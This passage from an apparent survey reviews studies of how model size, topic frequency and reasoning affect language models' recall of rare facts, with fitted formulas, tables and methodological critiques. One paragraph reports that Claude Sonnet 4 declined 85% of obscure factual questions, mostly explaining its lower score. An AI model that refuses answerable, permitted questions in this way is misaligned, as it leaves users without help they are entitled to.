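Developers have also changed how often a model encounters each fact. Pan and colleagues note that training mixtures often repeat trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They also list several methods for producing synthetic training text, including WRAP, which rewrites web documents, and RePro, which recycles documents that quality filters removed. In principle, rewriting gives a model the same fact in more than one wording, and recycling brings back rare facts it would otherwise never see. None of the benchmarks above measures how much either method contributed.

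Comparisons between models of similar size show how much these changes can matter. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) tested models on the Chinese sexagenary calendar, which numbers years and days in cycles of 60. Without reasoning, Qwen3 scored 49% with 14 billion parameters and 50% with 32 billion. The newer Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, scored 72%. The subject is narrow, and the gain isn't purely a matter of memory because some of the questions require calculation.

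Newer models don't always do better, however. On the questions from *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Qwen3.6-27B had complete recall on 10.15%, compared with 19.47% for Qwen3.5-27B, while the share of failures rose only from 25.05% to 28.06%. The newer model gave at least one verified answer and no wrong ones almost as often, but it was much less likely to give both verified answers. Post-training may have made it more likely to give only one answer.

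Reasoning can also raise scores without adding stored knowledge. It increased complete recall by 14.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with other evidence that models often store rare facts they fail to recall. The smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with reasoning, so some of the advantage of large models on this test comes from using their stored knowledge better.

Size still seems to matter when the training text is similar. OLMo-3-7B failed on 56.76% of the same questions and OLMo-3.1-32B on 24.31%, although both learned from the public collection in which Mozafari and colleagues counted names. The two models may differ in post-training, but that alone can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that closed-book accuracy also rose with size in a series of much smaller models trained on public text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* was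 therefore probably right that larger models can reliably store less popular facts, but its conclusion from the models of 2022 that larger size would hardly help in the long tail was premature. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) instead describes accuracy as an S-shaped function of model size and topic frequency, with accuracy on the rarest topics staying low until models are large enough to begin learning them.

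## Fitting factual recall to model size and topic frequency

The S-shaped curve in *Predictable Confabulations* comes from a formula that uses a model's parameter count and the number of published works on a topic to predict how well the model recalls scholarly references. The formula predicts that larger models do better on both common and rare topics, but the gap between common and rare topics widens up to about 200 billion parameters and then narrows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li found that accuracy on factual questions rose by about 16 points with every tenfold increase in size, while newer models did barely better than older ones of the same size. Neither study checked whether the models' wrong answers were more common in the training text than the right ones.

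### How the references were graded

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues) asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. It took the number of works on each topic from OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly literature. The counts range from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each one and compared its title, identifier, authors, year and venue with those of the best match it found.

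Each field has a weight. A matching field adds its weight to the score and a contradicted one subtracts it, while missing fields don't count. Suppose a reference has the right title (0.25), authors (0.20) and journal (0.15) but the wrong year (0.15) and no identifier. Its score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. Another model, Kimi K2, then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The reference's quality is the product of the two scores.

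The lookups seem reliable. Four human reviewers rated 288 of the references, and SourceVerify matched 94% of their ratings. It never accepted a fabricated reference, and every real reference it missed contained an error. The relevance scores are less reliable, because Kimi K2's ratings often differed from the human ratings on whether a reference was fully or partly relevant.

### The formula

Smith and colleagues fitted this curve:

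quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fit uses 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All are dense, meaning they use all their parameters on every token.

The paper defines P as the parameter count, but the coefficients only make sense if P is in billions. For a typical topic with about 38,000 works, the formula then gives a quality of 0.04 for a 1-billion-parameter model (P = 1) and 0.69 for the largest Llama model (P = 405). The measured averages were 0.08 for Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.64 and 0.70 for two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. With P = 1,000,000,000, even the smallest model would score above 0.999.

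According to the coefficients, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. By the same formula, a 70-billion-parameter model scores 0.5 on a topic with about 220,000 works, and a 405-billion-parameter model does so with about 780. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has.

The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.60). Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the older Llama 3.1 70B.

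### A common topic and a rare one

The table applies the formula to a topic with 1,200,000 works, about as many as climate change has, and to the topic with 32 works. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Parameters | Common topic | Rare topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
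| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 50 trillion | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

Both scores rise at every step. The gap between them is widest, at about 0.48, near 213 billion parameters. Below that size the common topic gains more from extra parameters, and above it the rare topic does. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the fitted models, and 50 trillion parameters is more than a hundred times the size of the largest one.

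The largest models in the 2022 studies, BLOOM and GPT-3, had about 175 billion parameters, slightly below the size at which the gap peaks. This formula would therefore predict a widening gap in those studies, although Smith and colleagues fitted it to newer models trained on more text.

Other comparisons of the same scores give different trends. The rare topic's disadvantage shrinks with each increase in model size if we take the ratio of the two scores. The common topic's score is 7.6 times the rare topic's at 1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times at 50 trillion. The disadvantage grows with each increase if we instead compare how far each topic falls short of a perfect score, since the rare topic's shortfall is 1.1 times the common topic's at 1 billion parameters and 7.6 times at 50 trillion.

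The data only weakly support the finding that the gap between the two topics widens and then narrows as models grow. The S-shaped function guarantees this pattern, because it takes both topics from near 0 to near 1. A simpler formula without σ, in which quality is a linear function of log₁₀ P and log₁₀ S, has a gap of about 0.37 at every size, yet it explains 57% of the variation in the tested range, nearly as much as the S-shaped one. The linear formula must eventually fail, since scores can't go below 0 or above 1.

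### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with the idea of superposition. A network represents a concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. If it has more concepts than dimensions, it can't keep all the directions at right angles, so some must overlap. Reading out one concept then also picks up a little of the others. If **v**ᵢ is the direction for concept i, the readout is

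rᵢ = **v**ᵢ·**v**ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ **v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. For nearly random directions in N dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√N, or 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000.

Smith and colleagues assume that a concept's signal gets stronger as the concept becomes more frequent in the training text, and that the model recalls the concept when this signal exceeds the interference. More parameters provide more dimensions, which reduces the interference. If signal strength is proportional to frequency, a model with four times as many dimensions can recall concepts half as frequent.

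The support for interference comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features, some much more frequent than others. In what they call weak superposition, the networks represented only the most frequent features. In strong superposition, the networks represented all the features with overlapping directions, and the error fell in proportion to 1/N. Four families of open language models matched the strong superposition pattern.

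The difference between the regimes resembles the dispute about frequency-driven errors, since rare features are missing in weak superposition but present and subject to interference in strong superposition. However, Liu and colleagues treated individual tokens as the features of language models, and a fact like Nokia's ownership of Bell Labs is not a token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also cautions that their measurements concern the model's output layer and don't identify what in the network as a whole causes error to fall with size.

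The step from superposition to the formula is even less rigorous. Smith and colleagues assume three power laws that their data can't test separately, and they chose σ because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, not because the theory requires it. The formula includes the number of works on a topic but not the frequency of any particular wrong answer, so it can't show whether the imbalance ratio affects errors.

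### Citations and fabricated references

If small models recall only what appears very often in their training text, the papers they recall correctly should be famous ones. Smith and colleagues tested this with citation counts. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 589 for a finetuned version of the 405B model. Across ten dense models, the median fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in size.

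Compared with the fitted curve, this is more direct evidence that larger models store rarer facts, because it concerns individual papers instead of whole topics. But the medians combine all topics. Larger models get more references right on narrow topics, where papers tend to have fewer citations, so part of the decline may come from the mix of topics.

The smallest models' errors look frequency-driven. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The share of references that SourceVerify could not confirm at all fell from 42% for Llama 3.1 8B to 13% for the basic 405-billion-parameter version. Smith and colleagues did not count how many of these fabrications used common names or titles, so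 it is unknown how frequency-driven errors change with model size.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the rare topic

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, was the largest model of known size in the study. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, while the formula predicted 0.91 and 0.56. The actual gap between the two topics, 0.47, is as wide as the formula predicts for a 405-billion-parameter model.

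The low score on the rare topic may be an exception. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no rank correlation with the number of works on each topic (0.02), while the median correlation for the 38 models was 0.55. Its average quality was 0.85 overall and about 0.87 on the other 23 topics. The task is also harder when few suitable works exist. For climate change, a model can pick ten famous papers from over a million, but for the rare topic OpenAlex finds only 32 works. A model that listed ten real papers about school dropout in general might score no more than 0.5, because they would be only partly relevant.

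Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the unrounded coefficients would give between about 32 and 35 trillion.

The choice of score matters more. Smith and colleagues also fitted the formula to a simpler measure, whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper. With those coefficients, the predicted score for the rare topic reaches 0.90 at only about 4 trillion parameters. The title measure is more lenient about other details. The formula fits both measures equally well (R² = 0.60), but neither estimate is a dependable forecast.

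### Whether size and frequency interact

The formula adds the effects of size and frequency before σ converts the total into a score, so it assumes that frequency adds the same amount at every size. The odds, quality / (1 − quality), are therefore about eight times as high for the common topic as for the rare one, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. This assumption is the point in dispute. The ratio of the odds should grow with size if larger models merge rare facts into common ones, and shrink if frequency stops mattering once a model has stored a fact.

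A test would add a term to the formula:

δ × log₁₀ P × log₁₀ S

A positive δ would mean larger models depend more on frequency, and a negative δ would mean they depend on it less. Smith and colleagues report no such test, but they released the data needed to run it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's near-zero correlation hints at a negative δ, but when nearly all scores are high, small random differences can hide the effect of frequency.

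In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text at controlled frequencies and trained models of several sizes. They found that a model reliably learned a biography only when its frequency exceeded a threshold, and that the threshold was proportional to size^(−1.15). A model ten times larger could therefore learn biographies about 14 times rarer. This rule combines size and frequency by adding their logarithms, as Smith and colleagues did, so it gives some support to the form they chose.

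However, the numbers differ greatly. In the reference formula, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for about a 1,650-fold drop in the number of works. The results probably differ because the number of works is a poor measure of how often a particular paper appeared in a model's training text. Each paper on a larger topic may be only slightly better known. The two results would agree if papers on a topic a thousand times larger appeared about 12 times as often in training. Smith and colleagues allow for such a relationship but can't measure it without the models' training text.

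The study also covers only one kind of fact, scholarly references, and all its topics and references are in English. The design is correlational, so differences in training between models could explain some of the apparent effect of size. One author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors ran the human check of the service and excluded his ratings. His stake calls for more caution about the service's accuracy than about the effect of size, which also appears in the title measure.

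### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Li started from the opposite problem of estimating the size of models whose developers keep it secret. He reasoned that a model has to store arbitrary facts because it can't infer them from general knowledge. If a college could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, the exact year takes about 9 bits to store. A model stores only a few bits per parameter, so the number of such facts it recalls puts a lower limit on its size.

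The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the year an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers or co-authors. Six models define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if Qwen3 235B answered it correctly and Qwen3 32B did not. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li tested 93 models with public parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, and fitted

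accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 40% at 10 billion, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at 1 trillion. The fit is close (R² = 0.91), partly because each model contributes a single average. The comparable figure for the average scores of the 16 dense models in *Predictable Confabulations* is 0.79.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used on each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Smith and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Kimi K2's 1 trillion total parameters are therefore probably a better guide to its factual recall than the 32 billion it uses on each token.

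The table shows how many percentage points each tier gained per tenfold increase in size, along with the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B.

| Tier | First model in the ladder to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.2 | 98% |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 98% |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 27.5 | 64% |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 29.7 | 36% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 | 15% |
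| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 | 6% |
| 7 | None | 2.2 | 8% |

The gap between tiers 1 and 4 narrowed by 22.5 points with each tenfold increase in size, while the gap between tiers 4 and 6 widened by 22 points. Whether larger models appear to close the popularity gap therefore depends on which facts count as rare. This agrees with the widening and narrowing in Smith and colleagues' formula, but the test design produces part of the pattern, because a tier-4 question is by definition one that a large model answered and a smaller one missed.

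The design also filters out inverse scaling. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model in the ladder answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. He treated this pattern as a sign of ambiguous wording, which it may often be, but it would also appear if the larger model had switched from the right answer to a common wrong one. The benchmark can therefore show that larger models recall more facts, but it can't rule out that they do worse on some.

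Li also compared the results with measures of popularity that didn't come from the models. For 78 questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated strongly (0.77) with the subject's Wikipedia page views. But not every fact about a famous subject is well known. For the most prominent institutions and places, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years. For the least prominent, the figures were 30% and 26%. A well-known bridge appears in many documents that never mention when it opened, which is another reason to distrust topic counts as a measure of how often a model saw a particular fact.

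#### Shared wrong answers

If frequency drove most errors on rare facts, models trained on similar text should often give the same wrong answer. Li tested this on questions from tiers 5 and 6 that both models in a pair attempted and got wrong. Models from different developers gave the same wrong answer in only 2% of these cases on average, with a median of zero. Versions of a model that appear to have the same parameters did so in roughly 30% to 55% of cases.

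This is only weak evidence against the idea that one common competitor usually wins. Many of the questions are about a year or a researcher's work, and these have dozens of plausible wrong answers, none of which need be much more common than the others. A question like "What is the capital of Canada?" would be a better test because it has an obvious competitor, Toronto.

#### Reliability of the first version

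Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reanalysed the first version of the study and found two serious problems. The scoring code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and this mostly helped small models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

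Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers and estimates GPT-5.5's size at 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. These problems affect the estimates for closed models much more than the basic finding that larger open models recall more obscure facts.

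#### Newer models of the same size

To check whether newer models know more at a given size, Li added release dates to the analysis for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month at equal size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The top of that range is only about 4 points a year. For example, the 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 scored 42.8% and 46.5%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 47.0%.

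Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size. Developers evidently made small models much better at reasoning without greatly improving their recall of obscure facts. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the flat trend in several ways, such as comparing models only within the same family, and it held each time.

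The result is hard to reconcile with the rough estimate from the BLOOM data that thirty times as much training text would add about 15 points. BLOOM was trained on much less text and may have had capacity for more facts, whereas small models released since 2023 may be closer to their limit. If so, more text would help a large model but do little for a small one. Developers may also have added text that repeats common facts or teaches reasoning, which would do little to improve recall of the facts in this test.

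Refusals could also hide some progress, because the benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of tier-5 questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, and Li attributes most of the drop to the refusals. The analysis by release date excludes both models because they are closed, but newer open models might also decline questions they could have answered.

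## Facts that models store but fail to recall

Neither accuracy scores nor the fitted curve in *Predictable Confabulations* can separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate the two and concluded that the best models store nearly every fact in their test, common or rare, but recall the rare ones less reliably. Models can therefore remain less accurate on rare facts even after they have stored most of them. However, some of the difference the researchers measured probably comes from their scoring rules, and they did not check whether the wrong answers were more common than the right ones.

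### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again started with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and must continue it. In the second, it receives the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more questions test knowledge without the Wikipedia text. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask which bassist started Love and Money with the former members of Friends Again. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson started with them. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

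Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and a grading model marked the responses. A model passes a question if more than half of its responses are right, not counting refusals and partly right answers. It encodes a fact if it passes either encoding question, and knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Suppose a model completes the Wikipedia text with "Bobby Paterson" five times out of eight and passes both direct questions. If it names Love and Money only four times out of eight on one of the reverse questions, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it.

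The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, meaning step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it had not stored.

### Storage and recall by model size

The table shows results for the four sizes of Gemma 3 and two leading models of 2025, as percentages of the gradable facts. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the percentage of encoded facts that each model recalled without thinking.

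| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Direct recall among encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 65 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 74 |

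From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures grew from 13% to 58% of all failures. GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 still failed to recall about a third of all facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall about a quarter.

Larger models seem to have better access to the facts they store, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access. In the last column, the 27-billion-parameter model directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6% for the 1-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model's encoded facts probably included many harder ones. Recall failures became a larger share of all failures mainly because encoding failures fell so quickly.

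Gemma 3 is the only family in the study with several models of known size, but its larger models were also trained on more text. The 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions differed least in training text, so they give the fairest comparison. The smaller one directly recalled 37% of the facts it had encoded and the larger one 47%, so size probably helps with recall as well as storage.

### Popular and rare facts

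Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which failed to encode many of the rare facts.

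Gemini-3-Pro both encoded and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, with no change in recall, this 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

In Gemini-3-Pro, rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to fail the encoding test (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail direct recall (36.7% against 15.4%). The factor of 11 is imprecise because only about two popular facts failed the encoding test. Even so, popularity seems to affect whether the model stores a fact. The effect looks small in percentage points because the model encodes nearly all facts in both groups.

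Thinking raised the recall of encoded rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3 points, which narrowed the gap between them to 12.5 points. However, it recovered 73% of the popular facts that the model had failed to recall directly and only 55% of the rare ones. The gap narrowed in only 8 of the 13 models, and not in GPT-4.1-mini or any of the Gemma models, none of which had special training in reasoning.

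### How far the scoring rules explain the gap

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. This difference alone could produce a large recall gap. Suppose a model passes each question about a popular fact with a probability of 95% and each question about a rare fact with a probability of 88%, whether or not it sees the Wikipedia text. If the results are independent, it will encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.6% of the rare ones, but know only 81% and 60%. The gap between popular and rare facts is then about 1 point for encoding and about 21 points for knowledge.

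Results on real questions are not independent, so the rules probably explain less of the actual gap than this. GPT-5's results on the direct questions give some idea of the rules' effect. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four knowledge questions for only about 65%. Many of its recall failures therefore came from the reverse questions, which ask for the band when the encoding test had asked for the bassist. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, and the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

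A cleaner test would compare answers to the same direct question with and without the Wikipedia text, separately for popular and rare facts. WikiProfile already includes both versions of the question.

The Wikipedia text may also help a model guess. It has a median length of about 100 words, and in the example it gives the band's city, its style of music and the names of the other founders. A model that had stored many other facts about Glasgow musicians might guess Paterson without having stored this one. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and a lucky guess would have to recur in most of the eight responses. But they did not measure how often models pass the encoding test on facts that can't have been in their training data, such as events after training ended.

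One result does suggest that the encoding test measures something real. In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Models might do better on easier facts in both tests, which would explain part of this difference.

#### Facts beyond Wikipedia's opening paragraphs

The near-complete storage applies only to Wikipedia facts of this kind. Developers often repeat Wikipedia in their training text, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have stored. Even a fact from the opening paragraph of a little-read article may have appeared many times in training, unlike a fact found only on one obscure web page.

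*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports less favorable results for randomly drawn subjects, measuring each subject's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts about the least popular group and 47% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% for both groups. These figures don't show how many of the missing facts the models had stored, but they give no reason to think that the models store all the facts about the least popular subjects.

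### Why thinking helps with simple facts

The WikiProfile questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) propose two mechanisms. One is extra computation, since each additional token gives the network another pass to process the question. The other is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

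One experiment tested the first mechanism by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple template questions. A single copy of the phrase did worse than the repeated version, so the length mattered, but making the filler longer eventually stopped helping.

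Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, only slightly better than the filler. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question and needed only one right answer. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. Over many attempts, this recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked better than filler of similar length.

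In one example, the model answering without reasoning gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. The Wikipedia text in the encoding test may similarly provide related facts that help a model retrieve something it has stored only weakly.

Priming can also mislead a model when the related facts it generates are wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They did not report results by popularity, so it is unclear whether false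 intermediate facts are a particular problem for rare subjects.

### What recall failures mean for the two explanations

The WikiProfile results count against the simplest version of the coverage gap, even if the scoring rules exaggerate the recall gap. They fit better with a version in which models can store facts more or less strongly. A model might store a rare fact well enough to complete the original paragraph but not to answer a bare question. In that case, more exposure to the fact or a larger model could still close the gap.

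Calderon and colleagues did not compare the frequencies of the right and wrong answers, so their results are not evidence of a lasting frequency bias either. Several other studies from 2026 come closer to testing for such a bias, but none counts how often the competing answers to stored rare facts appeared in the models' own training text.

#### Choosing between two similar scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one detail that rules one of them out. For example, a description might be of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. They also asked separately about the deciding facts.

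With little thinking, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 11.8% of the time. In 58% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across the eight combinations of model and thinking level, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. Supplying profiles of both scientists nearly eliminated the errors, so the models could usually compare the scientists correctly when given the facts.

Fame did not explain the mistakes. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 45–57% of the questions that models got wrong. The 61.3% figure provides a baseline of the kind that Kang and Choi's study lacked, and the comparison counts against a general preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations caused the mistakes, such as a strong link between one scientist and an award, but they did not measure frequencies in the training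 text.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested such associations in *When the Wrong Key Wins* by changing the training data. They created 50 pairs of fictional people who shared several facts, then varied how often the training text linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. In all three models they trained, greater imbalance shifted the model's preference towards the person more often linked to the fact. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. This is causal evidence that frequency can influence a choice between stored facts. However, the experiment measured shifts in probability, not how many answers became wrong, and it did not compare model sizes within a family.

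Strong associations don't necessarily cause errors. For the real scientists, Tong and colleagues measured how much more often a model mentioned a shared detail when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The average difference was 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 for those it got right.

#### Popular options on questions a model can answer

Abdallah and colleagues also tested models on facts they apparently knew. They asked five models questions without answer options, then gave each model multiple-choice versions of the questions it had answered correctly. When all the wrong options were more popular than the correct answer, average accuracy was 52%, and in 99.8% of the errors, the models chose a more popular option.

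The 99.8%, like their correlation, follows almost entirely from the design. The 52% shows that the models often failed to choose an answer they had just produced, but trouble with the multiple-choice format could also explain this. Testing the models on the same known questions with less popular wrong options would show how much popularity contributed.

#### Right answers inside the network

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined what happens inside a model when it gets a PopQA question wrong. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, looking only at the first token of each answer. In the eight models of the main study, they could identify the right token from the middle layers in 23–43% of failures, depending on the model and method, compared with 10–15% for a control trained on random labels. Some of these errors therefore occurred even though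 the network contained information about the right answer.

They then calculated how strongly each model favoured each token on average, regardless of the question. This average was higher for the chosen wrong token than for the right one in about 67–85% of failures, and it tended to be higher for more frequent tokens (a correlation of about 0.5). Some such preference is expected, because the researchers were looking at wrong tokens that the model had already chosen. They also measured how often tokens appear in general text, not how often an answer appears with the subject of the question.

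If frequency were the main cause, removing its influence should correct many of the errors, but it corrected few. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the model's final state associated with token frequency, the right token ranked first in only 2–5% of failures in the main models, compared with 0.5–2% after a random change of the same size. Raising the support for the right token to its typical level in successful answers corrected 83–92% of failures. This change requires knowing the answer, so its success doesn't identify the original cause. Still, the contrast suggests that although models favor common tokens, these usually outrank the right token because the signal for the right answer is weak.

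After this boost, the original wrong token would still have beaten the right one in 51% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 14% in the 14-billion-parameter model. The decline across the five Qwen3 models was not perfectly steady, and each model had its own set of failures and level of boost. Still, the results give no sign that competing tokens become harder to overcome as models grow.

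## Training runs on controlled sets of facts

When researchers control every fact in the training set and how often it appears, larger models usually learn more facts and make fewer mistakes. Studies from 2024 showed this with small models, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 found something similar for rare material mixed into web text. The exception is Zhang and colleagues, who report that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models. Their models may not have finished learning the rare facts, and even the smallest had so much spare capacity that extra size could hardly help.

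### The knowledge-graph study

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts in the form (subject, predicate, object). An album's track names and a person's date of birth are typical entries. The models had 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, 403 million or 1.61 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Each pass through the data included every fact once.

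| Share of the graph | Facts | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 million | 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 or 200 |
| 10% | 65 million | 1, 2, 10 or 20 |
| 100% | 558 million | 1 or 2 |

In the test, a model receives a subject and a predicate and supplies the object. An answer counts as a hallucination if the training data does not list it for that pair. For any one dataset, models that were larger or trained for longer generally hallucinated less. A model of a given size needed 20 or more passes through the training data to come close to its lowest hallucination rate.

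The largest model, trained longest on 1% of the graph, still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Most of these errors came from random sampling. When the researchers made the model always choose its most probable token, the rate fell to about 1.5%. However, when a question had several right answers, such as a paper's authors, models produced fewer of them under this setting. On facts outside the training set, every model had an error rate of at least 50%, and long training eventually raised it.

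A larger dataset raised the hallucination rate when model size and the number of passes stayed the same. More data usually improves a model trained on ordinary text, which repeats facts, but each new entry in the graph is one more thing to memorise. For the 1% dataset, the smallest model had about half a parameter per fact and the largest about 250. For the 10% dataset, the largest had only about 25.

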